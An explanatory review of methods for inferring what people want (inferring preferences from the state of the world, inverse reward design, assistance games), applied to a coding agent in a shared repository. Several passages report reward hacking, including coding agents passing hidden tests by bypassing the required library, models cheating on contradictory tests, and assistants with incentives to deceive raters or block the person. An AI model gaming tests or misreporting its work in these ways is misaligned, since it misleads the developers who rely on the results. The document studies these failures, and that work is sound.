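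Inferring what people want from the state of their surroundings could greatly reduce the feedback they need to give. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) notes that a method based on human feedback needed 750 comparisons to teach the simulated cheetah to run forward. But the states in the article's experiments came from programs that had already learned the skill, so the assumption that somebody had optimized the surroundings was true by design. That assumption is much less safe in a repository that several busy people share.

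People do infer what someone wanted from the traces they left. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger showed 40 participants 23 drawings of rooms, each with a pile of cookie crumbs, and asked where the visitor had been going and, if there were several doors, which one they had used. The answers correlated at 0.94 with those of a model that reconstructs the visitor's possible paths. However, participants knew from the instructions that each visitor went directly to one of three goals. An agent in a repository has no such guarantee, and it also has to draw up its own list of possible goals.

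### An unknown history

RLSP needs a value for $T$, the number of steps Alice has been acting, and the wrong value can change what it infers. If $T$ is too small, almost any goal could explain the one or two actions the robot assumes she took, so it stays uncertain. If $T$ is too large, the robot still learns what to avoid, because a vase that has survived for longer is stronger evidence that Alice protects it. But it gets worse at learning what to do. For example, if it assumes Alice collected only two apples in 100 steps, it will conclude that she can't have wanted apples very much.

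A repository records the date of every change, which helps, but calendar time is not the same as working time. Suppose a developer worked intensively on a migration for two days and then went on leave for six months. An agent will conclude that the migration was her priority if it counts only the two days, but that she hardly cared about it if it counts the six months.

RLSP also treats the observed state as the end of Alice's work, so a half-finished migration looks like the intended result. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) drops both assumptions. Its model considers pasts of every length and allows for someone who is still on the way to a goal. It assumes that the snapshot is equally likely to come from any point along the path, so each state on a 20-step path is half as likely to be the one observed as each state on a 10-step path. In one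 test, a fire alarm interrupts someone spelling a word with letter blocks, and the observer has to infer the word from the blocks left behind. Across the tests, the model's inferences correlated strongly with the judgements of 200 people.

This would let the agent consider "finish the migration" as an explanation for what it finds. But the model assumes that the person was still pursuing a goal when the snapshot was taken. A developer who has given up on the migration may leave behind the same scripts as one who left to deal with an alarm.

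### Neglect and deliberate preservation

Some states come about without anyone wanting them. As Lindner and colleagues note, a messy room is weak evidence of how clean Bob wants it if he has been too busy to tidy it. People also want some things they have never had to work for, such as oxygen in the atmosphere. Shah and colleagues explain that RLSP would not infer that people value this oxygen, because no human effort put it there.

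In the repository, the hardest case is a file that nobody has touched. Suppose the agent finds a two-year-old export script. The team may have forgotten it, in which case deleting it would be a small improvement, or they may be keeping it for an annual audit. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that if the record is the same in both situations, any method that uses only the record will choose the wrong action at least half the time in one of them.

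The proof relies on the record being the same in both situations. The method therefore has the same probability of deleting the script in both, and the same probability of keeping it. These two probabilities can't add up to more than one, so at least one of them is a half or less, and the method does badly in the situation where that action is right. Collecting more of the same record doesn't help.

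A good prior can still make the agent right on average. If nine in ten such scripts are abandoned, an agent that always deletes them will be right 90% of the time. But it will also delete every script that somebody kept on purpose, which is the more harmful kind of mistake.

The theorem applies only if the records are identical, so the agent should look for a difference between them. A comment such as "needed for the March audit" would probably settle whether the team wants the script, and so would a developer's answer to a question. Signs of effort can also help. Suppose somebody has deleted old scripts from the folder, and such a clean-up removes an unwanted script with probability 0.8 and a wanted one with probability 0.05. Surviving one clean-up raises the probability that the team wants the script from 0.5 to 0.83, and surviving three independent ones raises it to 0.99. The script's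 survival is then the same kind of evidence as the carpet that ten people walked around. If nobody has ever cleaned up the folder, the script's survival is not evidence that the team wants it.

### Several people with different aims

RLSP and Deep RLSP both assume that one person produced the observed state. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that in realistic settings many people act at once and limit what the others can do, and they expect this to require new algorithms.

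A database may be half-migrated because one developer moved half the tables to the new layout before a colleague who opposed the change blocked the rest. If the agent treats this as one person's work, it will infer that this person wanted the database left half-migrated, which neither developer did. A repository usually records who made each change, so the agent can discover that two people were involved, but it can't tell from the tables whose view should prevail.

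### A bias towards leaving things as they are

Even when all the assumptions hold, the inferred reward usually favours doing nothing. RLSP assumes that Alice has already arranged the world to suit her, so it tends to rate the observed state as the best one available. In the doctoral dissertation *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah calls this a "status quo bias" and concludes that a robot will usually need other evidence about preferences before it changes anything.

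In most of the grid worlds, the specified reward supplied that other evidence, but it can conflict with the inferred reward. If Alice's room is messy and she asks the robot to clean it, the inferred reward gives the robot no reason to tidy up. Shah and Krasheninnikov would ideally have the robot notice the conflict and ask Alice, but in their experiments it added the two rewards together. Shah and colleagues suggest separating what Alice was trying to do from what she wants to keep intact, so that the robot can avoid breaking her vases without taking over her errands. They also doubt that a robot should take on tasks it has inferred this way, since it might do them instead of the task Alice sets.

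The agent with the empty prompt has no specified reward to offset this bias. It can learn a good deal from the repository about what not to disturb. If several hundred tests pass, developers have almost certainly worked to keep them passing, and the agent shouldn't break them. The files are a much weaker guide to whether it should repair the failing test or finish the migration. For choices like these, researchers often give an agent more than a snapshot of its surroundings. In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), a model acting as a household robot has to infer a user's preference from the current environment, the user's past behaviour and an instruction.

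## Treating a partial specification as evidence: inverse reward design

An agent can learn from an instruction or a score what people want changed, which it usually can't learn from a snapshot of its surroundings. But whoever wrote the instruction or score was thinking of particular situations, and it may be a bad guide outside them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposed that an agent should treat a reward function as evidence about what the function's designer wants, and interpret it in light of the setting the designer had in mind.

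"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot, Rob, to reach a pot of gold. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward function that favours reaching the gold quickly and keeping off the grass where possible. Rob behaves well on her training maps. After deployment it comes across lava, which Alice never thought about. Her reward function gives lava an arbitrary value, and Rob drives into it if that is the shorter route.

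A reward function with a heavy penalty for lava would have made Rob behave exactly the same way on Alice's maps. She had no reason to prefer one version to the other, so Rob should consider both equally likely, whichever one she wrote down.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people understand language. A listener who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. Rob can reason the same way about grass. If Alice had not minded it, she would probably have written a reward function that sent him across it. He can't reason this way about lava, because nothing she wrote about lava could have changed what she saw.

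### From a proxy to a posterior

Let $\tilde M$ be the training setting, meaning its states, its actions and what each action leads to, but no rewards. A path $\xi$ through it has features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of squares of each terrain, and its reward is the weighted sum $w^\top \phi(\xi)$. The true weights are $w^*$, and Alice's proxy has the weights $\tilde w$. Finally, $\pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)$ is the probability that a robot optimizing the proxy in the training setting takes path $\xi$. Inverse reward design (IRD) assumes that

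$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\;\big|\;\xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

In words, Alice is more likely to write a proxy if the behaviour it produces in training earns a high true reward. This is Jeon and colleagues' choice model, with the possible proxies as the options. Here $\beta$ now measures how good a designer Alice is.

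Write $\tilde\phi$ for the average features of the behaviour that Alice's proxy produces in training. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over the true weights:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi_v)\,dv$$

Here $v$ runs over all the proxies Alice could have written, and $\tilde\phi_v$ gives the average features that proxy $v$ would produce. The normalizing term $\tilde Z(w)$ stops Rob from favouring weights just because they give every path a high reward. It is hard to compute because there may be infinitely many proxies, and Rob has to solve a planning problem for each one to find the behaviour it leads to.

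Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One draws a limited sample of proxies, plans for each and adds up the results. The other replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over paths, $Z(w) = \left(\int \exp(w^\top\phi(\xi))\,d\xi\right)^\beta$. This amounts to treating the proxy as a set of demonstrations. Rob works out how the proxy would make it behave on the training map, then infers a reward as if it had watched an expert behave that way $\beta$ times. The better Rob thinks Alice is at writing rewards, the larger $\beta$ is.

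### The lava example in numbers

Suppose a dirt square is worth −1 point to Rob, and a grass square is worth either −1 or −4 points, with equal probability. A lava square is worth −10, −1 or +8 points, each with probability 1/3. Rob has no reason to rule out the positive value. Hadfield-Menell said in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) that the unknown terrain could just as well be a magic carpet that carries the robot to the gold.

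On the training map, Rob can take six squares of dirt or three squares of grass. Alice's proxy sends it along the dirt. Say that half the proxies she could have written do this, that the other half send Rob over the grass, and that $\beta = 1$. The dirt path is worth −6. The grass is worth −12 if it costs 4 a square and −3 if it costs 1. The probability that Alice writes a proxy that keeps Rob on the dirt is then

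$$\frac{e^{-6}}{e^{-6}+e^{-12}} \approx 0.998 \;\text{ if grass costs 4}, \qquad \frac{e^{-6}}{e^{-6}+e^{-3}} \approx 0.047 \;\text{ if grass costs 1.}$$

Rob's probability that grass costs 4 rises from 0.5 to 0.95. The value of lava appears in neither expression, so the three possible values keep their probabilities of 1/3, and the posterior on lava is exactly as wide as the prior. (This assumes that Rob's prior treats lava and grass as unrelated.)

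On a new map, Rob can take a detour across six squares of dirt or go straight across two squares of dirt and one of lava.

| Route | Lava is −10 | Lava is −1 | Lava is +8 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | −12 | −3 | +6 | −3 | −12 |
| Round it | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

If Rob maximizes its expected reward, it drives into the lava. It would do the same if it took the proxy literally and the proxy happened to value lava like dirt, so the inference by itself hasn't changed Rob's behaviour at all. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that this is roughly what happens in practice. The paper therefore combines IRD with risk-averse planning, in which Rob draws a set of possible weights $\{w_i\}$ from the posterior and picks the path that does best under the worst of them:

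$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^\top \phi(\xi)$$

In the table, this sends Rob round the lava.

A worst-case planner's choice can depend on the baseline used to score paths. Adding the same constant to every path under one set of weights doesn't change which path those weights favour, but it can change which set of weights counts as the worst. Suppose Rob scores both routes relative to going through the lava. That route now scores 0 whatever lava is worth, while going round scores +6, −3 or −12. The worst case for going round is −12, so the cautious planner drives into the lava, even though its beliefs haven't changed.

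Somebody therefore has to choose a reference point, and that choice determines what Rob does when it is very unsure. If the starting position always counts as zero, Rob tends to stay where it is. If the average features from training count as zero, Rob tries to do something similar to what it did in training. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that an agent can't work out this fallback for itself, because it applies exactly when the agent doesn't know what to do.

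### Experiments in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps had 5% lava. They compared how often a robot that took the proxy literally and robots that used IRD and worst-case planning ran into lava.

In the simplest test, Rob had a feature for lava that had never been active in training, and IRD made it much better at avoiding lava. Another test imitated reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what people want. Rob had two sensors that always agreed on the training maps. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The literal robot could mistake lava for the target if its proxy relied on the first sensor. The IRD robot took into account that a proxy based on the other sensor would have worked just as well in training, so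 it went to the target that both sensors agreed on.

The harder tests had no lava feature. Rob saw only 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. IRD still worked about as well when Alice's proxy was a weighted sum of these raw numbers. All the methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target.

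These results are encouraging about the robot's caution, but they don't show how useful it was, because a robot that never left its starting square would have scored perfectly on this measure.

The model's assumptions about designers are fairly realistic, at least in one field. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports replies from researchers who had trained driving systems. All eight groups who described their process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the system drove acceptably. A reward function made this way is good evidence about the situations its designers tested, but much weaker evidence about others.

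### Asking the designer to choose between proxies

A finished proxy shows what Alice considers best in training, but not how she ranks the alternatives. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) obtains some of the missing information by asking her to choose between proxies.

In their example, an agent books flights for Alice, who would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts her reward function until the agent picks the best flight in the training set, a $7 nonstop flight, but she doesn't notice that she has left out the penalty for overnight flights. Later the agent buys a cheap overnight flight that she doesn't want. IRD alone would leave the agent unsure how much she minds flying overnight. The active version offers her two reward functions that both ignore layovers. One would choose a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8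 daytime flight. Alice picks the second, and the agent learns that she will pay extra to fly by day. Both flights are worse than the $7 one, so she would never have revealed this preference by describing her ideal choice.

The agent selects the question with the highest expected information gain. If $a$ is Alice's answer, $q$ the question and $\mathcal H$ entropy, a measure of uncertainty, the gain is

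$$\mathcal H[a \mid q] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{r^*}\big[\mathcal H[a \mid q, r^*]\big]$$

The first term is high when the agent can't predict the answer. The second term, which is subtracted, is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the agent knew what Alice wanted. It is high for questions she would find hard to answer. Unlike the value of information, the formula counts all information about her preferences, including information that wouldn't change what the agent does.

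Mindermann and colleagues tested this on simulated flights and a grid world. After as few as five answers, the agent made better choices in new settings than it did with ordinary IRD, even when the small questions were chosen at random. Actively chosen questions did better still. The agent could also ask Alice to set the weight of a single feature. But all the answers came from a simulated designer who followed the same formula that the agent used to interpret them, so the experiments can't show how well real people would answer.

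Active IRD doesn't solve the lava problem, because choosing between proxies on a map without lava can't reveal what Alice thinks of lava. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the agent proposes new environments instead. It looks for a situation in which its current uncertainty matters, shows it to the designer and asks for a reward function that works there. In a simulated driving task, this improved the car's behaviour in unseen situations faster than other ways of choosing environments. But the agent can only propose situations that its simulator can produce, so it can't show the designer lava if the simulator has none.

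### Writing one proxy for each environment

Designers often struggle to find one reward function that works everywhere, because fixing the behaviour in one environment breaks it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let them write a separate proxy for each environment and leave it to the robot to combine them. If the designer writes proxy $\tilde\theta_i$ for environment $\tilde M_i$, and each depends only on the true reward and that environment, the likelihoods multiply:

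$$P(\theta \mid \tilde\theta_{1:N}, \tilde M_{1:N}) \propto P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta, \tilde M_i)$$

The robot looks for a true reward $\theta$ under which every proxy would have been a sensible choice in its own environment, instead of averaging the proxies.

Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 participants who set reward weights for a grid world and 60 who set them for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Writing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all of them, and participants rated it 84.6% easier. The robot's regret, the true reward it loses compared with the best possible behaviour, was also 69.8% lower in new environments.

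In the grid world, the robot also performed better when it applied IRD to the single reward functions than when it took them literally. This is useful support for IRD because real people had written those proxies. But Ratner and colleagues had shown the participants the path the robot should take, so the participants didn't have to work out what they wanted, which is often the harder part of the job.

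The advantage also depended on how many of the five terrain types each environment contained, and was clearest with three or four. When every environment contained all five, the designer had to consider them all at once anyway, and with only two, both methods were easy.

### Test suites, metrics and READMEs

An agent that finds a test suite, a metric or a README could reason in a similar way. This extends the method by analogy, since the experiments above all used numerical rewards for robots, cars or flight bookings. The test suite corresponds to the proxy, and the code as it stood when developers wrote the tests corresponds to the training map.

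Suppose the repository has 300 passing tests, all older than the migration. None of them checks that customer records survive a change of layout, because nothing put the records at risk when the tests were written. The developers would have written the same tests however much or little they cared about the records. If all 300 tests still pass after the agent runs the migration, the agent has good evidence that the old features work but almost none that the records are intact.

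A README can go out of date in the same way. For example, an instruction to reset the database before running the tests may have been written when the database held only sample data, but following it now would delete real customer records. Before following the instruction, the agent can compare the date it was written with the database's history.

The analogy is weaker in one respect, because IRD assumes that the designer chose a proxy that works when a robot optimizes it. Developers usually write tests for colleagues who already want working software and need help catching mistakes. They may never have considered what would happen if something tried only to make the tests pass. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy in a way that suits this case better, as a reward that correlates with the true reward under some ordinary "base" way of behaving. Optimizing the proxy can break that correlation.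 For example, a falling number of open tickets is a good sign while people close tickets only after fixing the problem, but an agent could close them all without fixing anything. The paper proves that optimizing the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the base behaviour gives a guaranteed lower bound on the improvement in true reward. In a repository, this would favour the kinds of changes its developers normally make.

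Coding agents in 2026 often treated tests as the goal even when someone had told them what the goal was. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild a data table as a reusable library. The six runs without access to the 222 hidden tests produced real but incomplete libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. When the agents could run the tests, nearly every run passed 221 or 222. But in five of six such runs with GPT-5.5 and two of six with Claude Opus 4.7, the agent had put at least some of the required behaviour directly into a demonstration app, and the matching part of the library was missing or unused. Where it was unused, the researchers could disable it without changing the test results.

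Half of the runs with access to the tests had a prompt that described them as "a development aid, not as the goal". GPT-5.5 still bypassed its library in two of its three runs with that prompt, and in the third it never ran the tests. Ma and colleagues had only three runs for each combination of model and prompt, so the exact rates are uncertain. Applying IRD would have meant asking what else could explain a perfect score, since the tests couldn't distinguish a working library from a demonstration app that did everything itself.

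Tests can also be wrong in the setting they were made for. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) describes an automatically generated test that typed into a web page before the page was ready and lost the input. This fault in the test became a requirement for the rebuilt app. The original IRD handles such errors badly because it assumes that designers make random mistakes, not systematic ones.

A task's written description sometimes contradicts its tests. An agent that treats both as evidence should conclude that at least one is mistaken or out of date, and report the contradiction. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) found that leading models frequently cheated to pass tests that contradicted the description, and that stronger models generally cheated more often. *SpecGuard* (2026) looks for contradictions before the agent starts, by translating the description and the tests into the proof-checking language Lean.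 On one set of cases it reported nine conflicts, and Lean certified eight of them.

### What the agent has to know already

IRD works only if the agent knows which setting the proxy was designed for. Suppose Rob wrongly believes that Alice's training maps included the lava shortcut from the table. Her proxy values lava like dirt, so it would have sent Rob through the lava, and Rob infers that she was happy with that. By the same calculation as before, the probability that lava is worth −10 drops from 33% to about 0.1%. If Rob draws 100 samples from the posterior, it will probably never draw that value, in which case worst-case planning won't protect it.

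A robot trained on a fixed set of maps can have an exact record of them. If the setting exists only in the designer's head, Hadfield-Menell told AXRP, the agent has to estimate it, much as a good employee considers what situation the boss was imagining. A repository falls between these cases because the agent can recover the code that existed when somebody wrote a test, but not the future changes that person expected.

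The agent's features must also be able to represent whatever is new. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of terrain encoded as red, green and blue values. Probably no weighted sum of three colour values matches what Alice wants, in which case the true reward isn't among the candidates and inference can't find it. In a simulation by Mindermann and colleagues, the designer's true reward depended on combinations of features, but the agent assumed a simple weighted sum. The agent became confident but still performed badly in new settings. With a richer set of candidates, it learned the more complicated reward even though it asked only about simple ones.

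For the agent in the repository, a missing feature might be a legal duty to keep certain records for ten years. If the agent has never considered such duties, its uncertainty about the migration won't include them, and going ahead may look safe.

### The cost of caution

A planner that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would stay away from a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one in training. This is a serious problem in software, because most useful work creates something new. An agent that always planned for the worst case would never finish the migration, because the old tests are consistent with some set of wishes under which finishing it would be a disaster.

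Planning for the worst case also ignores how likely that case is. In the table, Rob would avoid the lava even if it had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmful, as long as that possibility was among the samples. Rob's behaviour can therefore depend on how many samples it draws. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that using the posterior to ask the designer follow-up questions would be better than using it only to be cautious.

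Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised a separate worry, that an agent that interprets its instructions may be harder to predict than one that follows them literally. He compared a text editor, which does exactly what he types, with a search engine, which guesses what he means. Hadfield-Menell replied that in complex settings, predictable often means "predictably bad". That fairly describes the robot that drives into lava, but a developer might still prefer an agent that runs only the commands in the README, because they can check those in advance.

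### How much a fixed proxy can convey

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a proxy must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximize it. Their agent knows its environment fully and maximizes a fixed proxy $\hat r$, which depends only on the outcome. The designer's true reward is $r^*$. If the agent's average true reward is to reach a safety threshold $V^\dagger$, then under their assumptions

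$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sup_{o} p_{\text{att}}(o)}\;\, d_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\text{Bern}(\overline V + \overline\sigma/2)\big)$$

The left side is the number of bits of information the proxy carries about the true reward. On the right, $p_{\text{att}}(o)$ is the probability that a capable agent could bring about outcome $o$ if it tried, averaged over possible environments. The formula uses the highest such probability. $\overline V$ and $\overline\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximizes a proxy with no information about what the designer wants. The last factor measures how far apart two coin-flip probabilities are: $d_{\text{KL}}(\text{Bern}(p)\|\text{Bern}(q)) = p\log_2\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}$.

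The bound grows when individual outcomes are hard to attain, because the agent will often find that the outcome the proxy ranks highest is impossible and move on to the next. The proxy must therefore rank many outcomes correctly.

With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $\overline V + \overline\sigma/2 = 0.01$ and a highest attainability of one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is easily achievable. Marklund and colleagues expect the bound to be far larger in practice. For a coding agent, they suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. These are rough estimates and not part of the proof.

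The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one is good reveals nothing about a similar one. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes with the same reward, but still treats the groups as independent. People's real preferences have much more structure, and cautious planning depends on that structure. For example, Rob keeps to dirt paths because dirt was fine before.

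Where the theorem's assumptions hold, its conclusion applies to IRD too. Once Rob has its samples from the posterior, both their average and their worst case are fixed functions of the outcome, so Rob is still maximizing a fixed proxy, although a more careful one than Alice wrote. Bayesian inference can only make better use of the information already in her reward function and training maps.

A third, more encouraging theorem shows that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can improve on acting without any, provided that the agent optimizes it only gently and stays close to how it would behave with no information. Marklund and colleagues also suggest letting the agent keep learning what people want as it works, from their feedback, their answers to its questions and the environment. They leave open how much this would reduce the danger. In a repository, at least,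 new evidence keeps arriving, because developers commit, review and abandon work long after they have written the tests.

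## Inferring the task from what people do and leave unfinished

If a developer is working while the agent runs, everything she does is a new cue to what the task is. The agent can interpret these cues by inverse planning, which means working out how somebody with a given goal would act, then raising the probability of the goals that would explain her actions. When nobody is working, the messages, calendar entries and documents people have left may still show what they asked for, promised or began.

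### Two moves by a developer

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, model a person as a planner who usually picks actions that lead cheaply to the goal. Let $C_g(s,a)$ be the expected cost of reaching goal $g$ if the person takes action $a$ in state $s$. For somebody acting alone, the likelihood of an action is then

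$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp(-\beta\, C_g(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(-\beta\, C_g(s,a'))}$$

This is the choice model from Jeon and colleagues, with actions as the options and cost in place of reward. As before, $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses well.

Suppose a developer logs in and the agent thinks she is equally likely to be finishing the migration or fixing the failing test. She could start with the list of database tables or with the test's log, and she opens the list. Say that this saves her one step if she is after the migration and costs her one extra step if she is after the test. With $\beta = 1$, the likelihoods are 0.73 and 0.27. Next she starts a backup of the database instead of opening the test file. If this is two steps better for the migration and three steps worse for the test, the likelihoods are 0.88 and 0.047. After both moves,

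$$P(\text{migration}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.73 \times 0.88}{0.5 \times 0.73 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.27 \times 0.047} \approx 0.98$$

If she is easily distracted and $\beta$ is only 0.2, the same two moves raise the probability to 0.67. The agent would have learned nothing about her goal if she had begun by reading her email, because that makes equal sense under both goals.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues infer a person's goal from both what the person does and what they say. In one example, someone asks for "the red key" when several keys are red, and the agent picks the one that fits the route the person seems to be taking. Their agent was more accurate and more helpful than one that took instructions literally, and its guesses closely matched those of human raters. But it had only four coloured gems or 6 to 12 household tasks to choose from, so it could check every possible goal.

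### Why the agent's own moves are not evidence

An agent that helps while it watches can mistakenly treat its own actions as evidence of the person's goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model the person as planning both their own actions and the assistant's, so an outside observer should learn from what both of them do. But the assistant's own actions give it no new evidence about the goal, because it chose them based on its own guess and the person had no say in them.

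Suppose the developer's plan for the migration has the agent copying tables, and her plan for the test leaves it idle. Suppose also that an agent following the migration plan would be idle on any turn with probability 0.2, and one following the test plan with probability 0.9. The agent does nothing for two turns while it decides. If it counts its own idleness as evidence, its probability for the migration falls from 0.98 to 0.71. After two more idle turns, the probability is down to 0.11, and the agent's own inaction has made it less likely to help, even if the developer has done nothing new.

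The remedy is to treat the agent's moves as interventions, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write with the "do" notation from the study of causes. Leaving out speech, the posterior becomes

$$P\big(g \mid a^h_{1:T}, \mathrm{do}(a^r_{1:T})\big) \;\propto\; P(g)\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a^h_t \mid s_t, g)$$

where $a^h$ are the person's actions and $a^r$ the agent's. The agent's actions still affect the states $s_t$ to which the person responds, but their own likelihood drops out.

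The same rule matters for an agent that runs every night. If it wrote two of the migration scripts itself last week, those scripts aren't evidence that the team wants the migration. The developers' later decision to merge or revert them is evidence, because a person made it.

### A reward that only one player knows

An assistance game turns this situation into a problem that an agent can be optimized for. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but the reward depends on parameters $\theta$ that only the person knows. The aim is to find a pair of strategies that maximizes the total

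$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big]$$

where $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the strategies of the person and the assistant, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes the advantages of assistance games over training on people's ratings. An assistant that maximizes ratings has a reason to deceive, because raters can be fooled. In an assistance game, the assistant gains nothing from a person's mistaken approval, because its reward depends on the person's real goal. It also has a reason to find out what that goal is, and to do work that complements the person's instead of just predicting their next step.

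However, assistance games are very hard to solve because the assistant has to plan while tracking every goal the person might have, and it needs an accurate model of how people behave. Earlier experiments therefore used tiny worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals.

### Building a house from a hidden blueprint

Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger game in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. The person has a blueprint of a house that the assistant never sees. There are about $10^{400}$ possible goals. Each block that either player correctly places or removes earns both of them one point, and each mistake loses a point.

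If the assistant thinks a block has probability $p$ of being right, placing it earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ points on average, so it should place the block only if $p$ is above one half. This helps explain why a standard learning algorithm, PPO, failed. At the start of training, almost every guess was wrong, so the assistant learned to build little or nothing. Even the best-tuned version contributed only about 7% of the house.

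AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It adapts AlphaZero, the system that taught itself chess and Go, and works in a loop:

1. A neural network reads the history of the game. It predicts which block belongs at each location, what the person will do next, which actions look promising and how many points are still to come.
2. A search procedure uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of moves, averaging the reward over the goals the network considers possible.
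3. The assistant acts on the result of the search.
4. After each batch of play, training adjusts the network to match the real blueprints, the person's real moves, the search results and the points scored.

Step 4 can use the real blueprint because it happens during training. With a new house, the assistant must infer the blueprint from the person's actions. In tests with a simulated person, it built 27% of the house and cut the person's actions from 200 to 158. It did equally well when the researchers turned off the search during testing, so the network had learned most of what the search could contribute.

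The assistants' performance depended heavily on which simulated person they were trained with. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried planners that pursue the goal almost optimally, the usual assumption in inverse planning. After five minutes, these planners had finished at least 96% of the house, while real players had finished 42%. They also predicted real players' moves badly, and assistants trained with them did worst. A model that imitated five real players predicted moves much better but built too slowly. The best assistants were trained with a model that combined imitation with planning and built at about the speed of a real player.

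The researchers used that simulated person to compare AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like today's language models. One learned to predict a builder's next action, much as a code-completion tool predicts the next line. The other had the same training and then learned to imitate an expert human helper.

| Assistant | Person's actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|
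| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the next action | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then each built a house under four conditions: alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. The way it learned from corrections impressed several of them. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

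This is good evidence that an agent can infer a complicated goal from actions alone, at least under favourable conditions. The assistant had practised on houses from the same collection, it could assume that the player was building a house, and a wrong block took only one move to remove. An agent in a repository may have none of these advantages. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the method to coding by using a set of hidden tests to represent the goal, but this would bring back the problem that tests are only a proxy.

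In one attempt to make PPO work better, the researchers rewarded the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. This made it build slightly more, but they note that such an assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it can place the blocks instead.

### Moves that people make to be understood

So far we have assumed that the person acts as if alone. A person who knows that an agent is watching may choose an action partly because it is easy to interpret. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that an agent that ignores this can become impossible to steer, even when the person makes no mistakes.

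In one example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes and have already stacked two blocks. The "wide" shape needs two more blocks at the side, while the "tall" shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person places one of the remaining blocks and the robot places the other.

Suppose the person wants the wide shape and puts a block at the side. The robot reasons that somebody who wanted the wide shape would certainly do this, while somebody who wanted the tall one would do it half the time. If its prior for the wide shape is $b$, its posterior is

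$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac12(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If the robot's prior for the wide shape is 0.2, the person's move raises it only to 0.33. The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. The person had no better move, since putting a block on top would also have been wrong. For any prior below one third, the person cannot get the wide shape whatever they do, and assuming a more rational person doesn't help.

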